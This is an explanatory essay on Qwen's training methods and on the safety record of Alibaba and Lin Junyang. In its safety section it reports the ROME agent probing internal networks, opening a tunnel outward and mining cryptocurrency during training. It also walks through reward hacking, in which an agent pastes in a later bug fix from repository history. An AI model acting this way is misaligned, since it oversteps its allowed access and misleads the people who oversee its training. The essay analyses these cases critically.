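At the start of 2025, many in the Qwen team wanted one model that could answer simple questions immediately and reason at length about hard ones. Ideally, the model itself would determine how much reasoning a question needed. Qwen3 took a first step towards this with hybrid thinking, which lets the user turn reasoning on or off and set a thinking budget. If a problem needs 8,000 tokens of reasoning and the budget is 4,000, the model stops halfway and has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far.

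Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe four stages of post-training for the largest models:

1. A "cold start", in which the model learns from worked examples of long reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In 170 training steps, the 235B model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1.
3. "Thinking mode fusion", in which the model trains on a mixture of long reasoning and direct answers, with a marker in the prompt to tell it which the user wants.
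4. General reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, such as following instructions, keeping to a format and using tools.

The smaller models mostly learned from the outputs of the larger ones instead.

In his essay, Lin blamed the data for the problems that followed. Companies use instruct models for large volumes of repetitive work, such as labelling or rewriting text, and want short, cheap answers in exactly the right format. A thinking model should spend more tokens on a difficult problem and explore several approaches. When one model is trained on carelessly mixed examples of both behaviours, its reasoning becomes bloated and indecisive, and its direct answers become less reliable and more expensive.

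The technical report contains some evidence of this conflict. On the 2024 AIME, the 32B model scored 83.8 in thinking mode after the second stage and 81.4 after the fourth. Its score on a coding benchmark also fell, from 68.4 to 65.7. The team suspected that training on broader tasks had weakened the model's specialised abilities, and it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

Customers gave the team another reason to change course. According to Wallstreetcn's transcript, Lin said that over 90 percent of them no longer used the thinking model, and that the April release had faults in both its data and the merging. In July 2025 the team released separate instruct and thinking versions of its 235B and 30B models. Lin was proud of the new instruct model, which scored about 70 on AIME, while the April version had scored little more than 20 without thinking. The thinking version could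 reach 90. These gains can't all be attributed to the separation, because the team had also improved the data, and an instruct model can still write out intermediate steps in its answer.

Other laboratories kept the combined design. Anthropic had introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a hybrid, and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's V3.1 followed. Lin did not think they were wrong. He still considered a single model the right goal, provided that it offered a smooth range of effort and didn't behave like two personalities stitched together. In February 2026 the Qwen team returned to one model with Qwen3.5, which reasons by default but lets users turn reasoning off. The episode is therefore evidence against the way the team first merged the two modes, and much weaker evidence against merging them at all.

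### Group Sequence Policy Optimization

The team also changed its reinforcement learning method. Many laboratories used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

The complication is that the model changes during training while it is still learning from answers that an earlier version wrote. GRPO corrects for this token by token. It divides the probability that the current model gives a token by the probability that the earlier version gave it, and uses this ratio as a weight. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that single-token ratios add noise, which builds up over long answers and can make training collapse. Lin was the last of the paper's twelve authors. Since the reward applies to a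 whole answer, they calculate one ratio for the whole answer too:

```
s = (p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))^(1/n) = (r1 × r2 × ... × rn)^(1/n)
```

Here x is the question, y is an answer of n tokens, p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the earlier and current models give to that answer, and r1 to rn are the ratios for its tokens.

If an answer has two tokens with ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, their product is 0.75, so the current model is three quarters as likely to write this answer as the earlier one was. GRPO would give the first token three times the weight of the second, before any limits apply, though both earned the same reward. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives both tokens a weight of about 0.87, the square root of 0.75.

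The exponent 1/n keeps long answers comparable with short ones. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, their product would be about 21,000, but the normalised ratio would still be 1.01. Both methods also stop moving a ratio further from 1 once it passes a set limit. GSPO applies this limit to whole answers, so it discards many more tokens than GRPO. It still learned faster with the same computing power in the team's tests on mathematics and programming.

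GSPO helped mixture-of-experts models most. In the 30B-A3B model, a single training update changed about 10 percent of the experts that processed the same answer. When a token goes through different experts, its probability can jump, and GRPO's ratios become erratic. The team had previously dealt with this by recording which experts the earlier model used and forcing the current one to reuse them, which took extra memory and communication between chips. With GSPO, training was stable without this workaround, because one token's jump has little effect on an average over thousands of tokens. The developers made these comparisons themselves, mainly on one model, but they trusted the method enough to use it for the Qwen3 models of July 2025. GSPO is a good example of what Lin meant by designing algorithms and infrastructure together.

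A second paper, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), changed the design of attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads, and the paper added a small learned gate after each head that can reduce its output depending on the current token. The team compared about 30 variants on models of up to 15 billion parameters, training on as many as 3.5 trillion tokens. The gate improved the models' scores and made training more stable. Models often attend to the first token of a text for no useful reason, and the gate cut that token's share of attention from about 47 to 5 percent. Lin was again the last author. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and the team built the gate into Qwen3-Next.

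## His statements on safety, Qwen's measures and outside tests

Lin has said little about safety in public, and his two clearest statements both concern agents. He made the first on the AGI-Next panel in January 2026, just after suggesting that future models might start work without a human instruction. In the fuller transcript published by Wallstreetcn, he said this raised a new problem, safety, and that he was very concerned about it. He worried about a model saying things it shouldn't, but more about it doing things it shouldn't, such as coming up with some ideas of its own and throwing a bomb into a conference hall. He compared the developer's job to raising a child, in whom parents have to instil "some correct directions".

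In Geopolitechs' condensed translation, Lin calls this "behavioral safety" and says that the child needs both abilities and the right values. The term and the mention of abilities appear only there, so they may be the translator's. ChinaTalk's abridged version omits the passage. In both translations that include it, the same danger worries Lin more. He also wants to go ahead in both, since he goes on to call this kind of learning an important next step.

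His worry makes sense, because a chatbot's bad advice does no harm until a person follows it, whereas an agent can act before anyone has read what it wrote. Alibaba had already seen a mild case, described in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. Alibaba researchers were training ROME, an agent with 30 billion parameters, in a routine reinforcement learning run. Without being told to, ROME probed internal networks, opened an encrypted tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The company's firewall flagged a burst of security violations before the researchers noticed the behavior, and the suspicious traffic kept coinciding with particular training episodes. The researchers reported the incident in a 2025 paper. Nothing connects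 Lin to ROME, but a filter that looks for offensive or illegal text would probably have missed what it did.

### Reward hacking

Lin made his second statement in the March 2026 essay on agentic thinking, where he calls reward hacking the hardest challenge in training agents. A model hacks its reward when it scores well in training through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. He thinks this becomes much more dangerous once a model has useful tools, because every tool offers new ways to cheat. A model that can search the web might look up the answers to its training problems. A coding agent might misuse logs or exploit "future information in a repository", which holds a software project's files and their history.

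For an example of the last one, suppose developers train an agent on old bugs. They give it a project's code from before programmers fixed a bug, and reward it if the project's tests pass after its changes. If the code comes with the project's later history, the agent can find the programmers' fix and paste it in. It then earns the same reward as it would for solving the problem itself, so training makes it more likely to look for the fix next time, while its developers see its score rise. Lin warns that an environment with such leaks can make a model "look superhuman while actually training it to cheat".

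He expects the next serious research problems to include designing better environments, making evaluators harder to fool, and developing protocols against cheating. He also wants "more principled interfaces" between a model and the world it acts on. For the bug-fixing agent, this could mean deleting the later history, blocking searches for the fix, and keeping a second set of tests that the agent never sees. Lin lists these topics without proposing methods, and he remains confident that models with tools are the right direction.

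The essay treats reward hacking mainly as something that spoils training, and doesn't discuss harm to people. An agent that has learned to cheat may also cheat its users, but the two problems don't always have the same remedy. It's hard to see how mining cryptocurrency would have raised ROME's score, so a better evaluator might not have prevented it. Tighter limits on what the agent could access would have been more useful.

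Lin doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic AI risks, regulation or the misuse of open weights. His silence is poor evidence of what he thinks, because at AGI-Next he was still an Alibaba employee and told the moderator that he couldn't directly comment on company strategy. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks in public.

### The team's safety tests and Qwen3Guard

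While Lin led Qwen, the team's published safety work dealt mostly with what models say. For the 2024 Qwen2 technical report, the team took prompts written to get around a model's safety training, translated them into several languages and counted the harmful answers. The prompts covered illegal activity, fraud, pornography and invasions of privacy. The 72B model did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 and clearly better than Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral. It did worst on pornography, where the team acknowledged room for improvement.

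In September 2025 the team released Qwen3Guard, a guard model, which checks another model's prompts and answers. Many guard models sort text into safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third class, "controversial", for text that may be judged harmful or not depending on the context or who is judging. A company that runs a children's app can then block controversial answers, and one that serves adult researchers can allow them, without either having to train its own classifier.

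Qwen3Guard comes in two versions. One classifies a complete prompt or answer. The streaming version checks each token while the main model is still generating, so an operator can cut off an answer before the user has seen all of it. Both come in sizes from 0.6B to 8B and cover 119 languages and dialects. The team reported that Qwen3Guard classified prompts and answers better than rival guard models on English, Chinese and multilingual tests. It also fits Alibaba's business, and in his AGI-Next talk Lin mentioned guardrails among the services the team provides to cloud customers. But Qwen3Guard does little about the danger that worried Lin most, because it judges text, and a command that opens a network connection can look harmless as text.

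Alibaba's rules for users have a similar emphasis. In *Model Governance*, the company prohibits using Qwen to exploit children, invade privacy, promote violence or terrorism, commit fraud or traffic people. It also tells users to have a qualified professional review high-risk medical, legal and financial decisions. It enforces these rules through automated checks, human review and user reports, and can limit accounts or suspend access. It doesn't name any ability that would lead it to withhold a model.

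Several American companies have published a safety framework, a document that describes which capabilities would be dangerous and what the company would do if a model had them. Alibaba has not, according to the Future of Life Institute, though it has signed a set of Chinese industry commitments. The institute also reviewed what Alibaba had published about its flagship model, which the institute calls Qwen 3.5 Max. It found no tests for dangerous capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or manipulation, and no mention of outside testing before release. Alibaba may run such tests privately, but outsiders can't check how dangerous it believes its models to be.

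### Grades and benchmark scores

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Alibaba received a D-, scoring 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Its best grade was a C- for current harms, and it failed both risk assessment and existential safety. Anthropic came first with a C+.

Alibaba came sixth, although its score was slightly lower than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, where it had scored 0.98 and come last of eight companies. It rose because xAI's and DeepSeek's scores fell further and Mistral, which was new to the index, scored lower than Alibaba.

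The grade reflects disclosure as well as practice. Alibaba was one of four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The full index still prints survey answers about emergency procedures in Alibaba's row, but they probably belong to another company and shouldn't count in Alibaba's favour. Two of the 37 indicators measure cooperation with the institute itself, namely answering its survey and endorsing its statement on superintelligence. Even so, a company that had published serious tests of dangerous capabilities would be very unlikely to have failed in risk assessment.

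The index also collects public benchmark results, and Alibaba did better on these than the reviewers expected. The table compares Alibaba's closed model Qwen3.6-Max-Preview with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which come from the two companies with the highest overall grades.

| Test | What it measures | Better score | Qwen | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Average of five tests, including harmful requests and social bias | Higher | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
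| AIR-Bench | Refusing requests that break regulations or company policies | Higher | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Virology | Answering hazardous expert questions | Lower | 99.5 | 42.3 | 84.0 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | Lower | 38.5 | 17.1 | 9.9 |
| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | Lower | 60.1 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| TextQuests | Needless harm in adventure games | Lower | 17.2 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
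| Agent Red Teaming | Giving in to attacks on agents | Lower | No result | 44.5 | 41.5 |

Qwen had the highest HELM Safety score of the eight models with results. It refused nearly all plainly harmful requests and seldom refused harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

Qwen did much worse on virology, where experts had selected questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone misuse a virus. The index calls the score a refusal rate but counts lower scores as better, so Qwen's 99.5 must mean that it answered almost all of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same score, and the DeepSeek and Mistral models answered every question, so the problem isn't unique to Alibaba. A good score on ordinary harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse specialised ones.

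Qwen had mixed results on the tests closest to Lin's concern about behaviour. It did worse than every model except Mistral's on deception in Machiavelli, but better than every model except xAI's in TextQuests. Text games are a weak substitute for work with real tools. Agent Red Teaming, which measures whether agents can be tricked into leaking confidential information or taking forbidden actions, would have been more informative, but it is the only test with no result for Qwen.

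Alibaba released this model after Lin had left, so the scores reflect Alibaba's recent training more than they reflect the models he led. The model is also closed, so its results can't show how a downloaded model behaves after someone has altered it.

### Political content

A model may refuse a request to protect people from harm or to keep its company within the law, and in China these purposes often differ. Binding national rules require companies to file their algorithms with the authorities, assess security before launch, keep records of training data, label generated content and make their models refuse certain requests. The heaviest penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. But no binding national rule explicitly covers the risks of the most advanced models, such as help with weapons. A non-binding government framework calls for attention to weapons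 knowledge and loss of control.

Some content rules prevent harm, such as those that protect children. Others limit political discussion, and avoiding a sensitive historical event doesn't protect anyone from a weapon or a fraud. A single refusal rate can't separate the two. Qwen3Guard also mixes them to some extent, since its categories include "politically sensitive topics" alongside violence and self-harm. The team defines the political category fairly narrowly, as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures, but its scope in practice depends on who decides what is false.

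Willison (2024) described an early test of Qwen2's political answers. Leonard Lin, who is not Lin Junyang, spent a weekend questioning the instruct model and found that its answers were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so one screenshot is weak evidence of how the model behaves. The test was informal and doesn't establish how often Qwen2 refused or repeated an official position, or how later generations behave. A proper test would ask the model many questions in several wordings and languages, then count refusals, omissions and false statements separately.

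### Safety after the weights are released

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, correct faults and withdraw the model. It can do none of this with a copy someone else has downloaded. Deleting the original files doesn't delete the copies, and a new version protects only those who install it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer may never find out about a violation.

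Safeguards inside the model are fragile too. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through changes to its weights, and anyone who has the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. Qwen3Guard doesn't solve this, because it is a separate program that a user can leave out. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models, or in the comparable open releases from Meta, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral.

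How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A 0.6B model that helps a student finish a degree is unlikely to give an attacker much that a search engine wouldn't. More capable models call for more caution, particularly if they can do something dangerous that no freely available model could do before. Tests of dangerous capabilities would help show when a model reaches that point, so their absence from Alibaba's publications matters more for open models than for closed ones.

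Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* argues that openness itself improves safety, because researchers, companies and civil society can examine a model and find its weaknesses early. The discovery of contamination in Qwen2.5 supports this to some extent. But scrutiny works best when the developer can act on the findings, and Alibaba can't repair copies already in use.

Willison (2025) quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert on companies that refuse to use Chinese models even on their own machines, where the weights can't send anything back to Alibaba. Lambert argued that without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would put hidden weaknesses in the code it writes. That doesn't mean Qwen does so, and the same doubt applies to any open model, from any country, if its developers keep their training data private.

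Alibaba also accepts part of the case against openness. It says it offers its most capable models only through its own services so that it can monitor their use and respond quickly to new threats. This policy is reasonable, but it is also the profitable one. Alibaba departed from it with Qwen3.8-Max and returned to it with Qwen4-Max. If the company had made both decisions on safety grounds, it would probably have published tests showing that the first model was safe to release and the second was not.

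The Chinese government hasn't settled the matter for Alibaba. In a 2026 speech, Xi Jinping's first point about how AI should develop was openness, but his second was to "ensure security and controllability". Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* therefore cautions against reading the speech as an unqualified endorsement of open weights.
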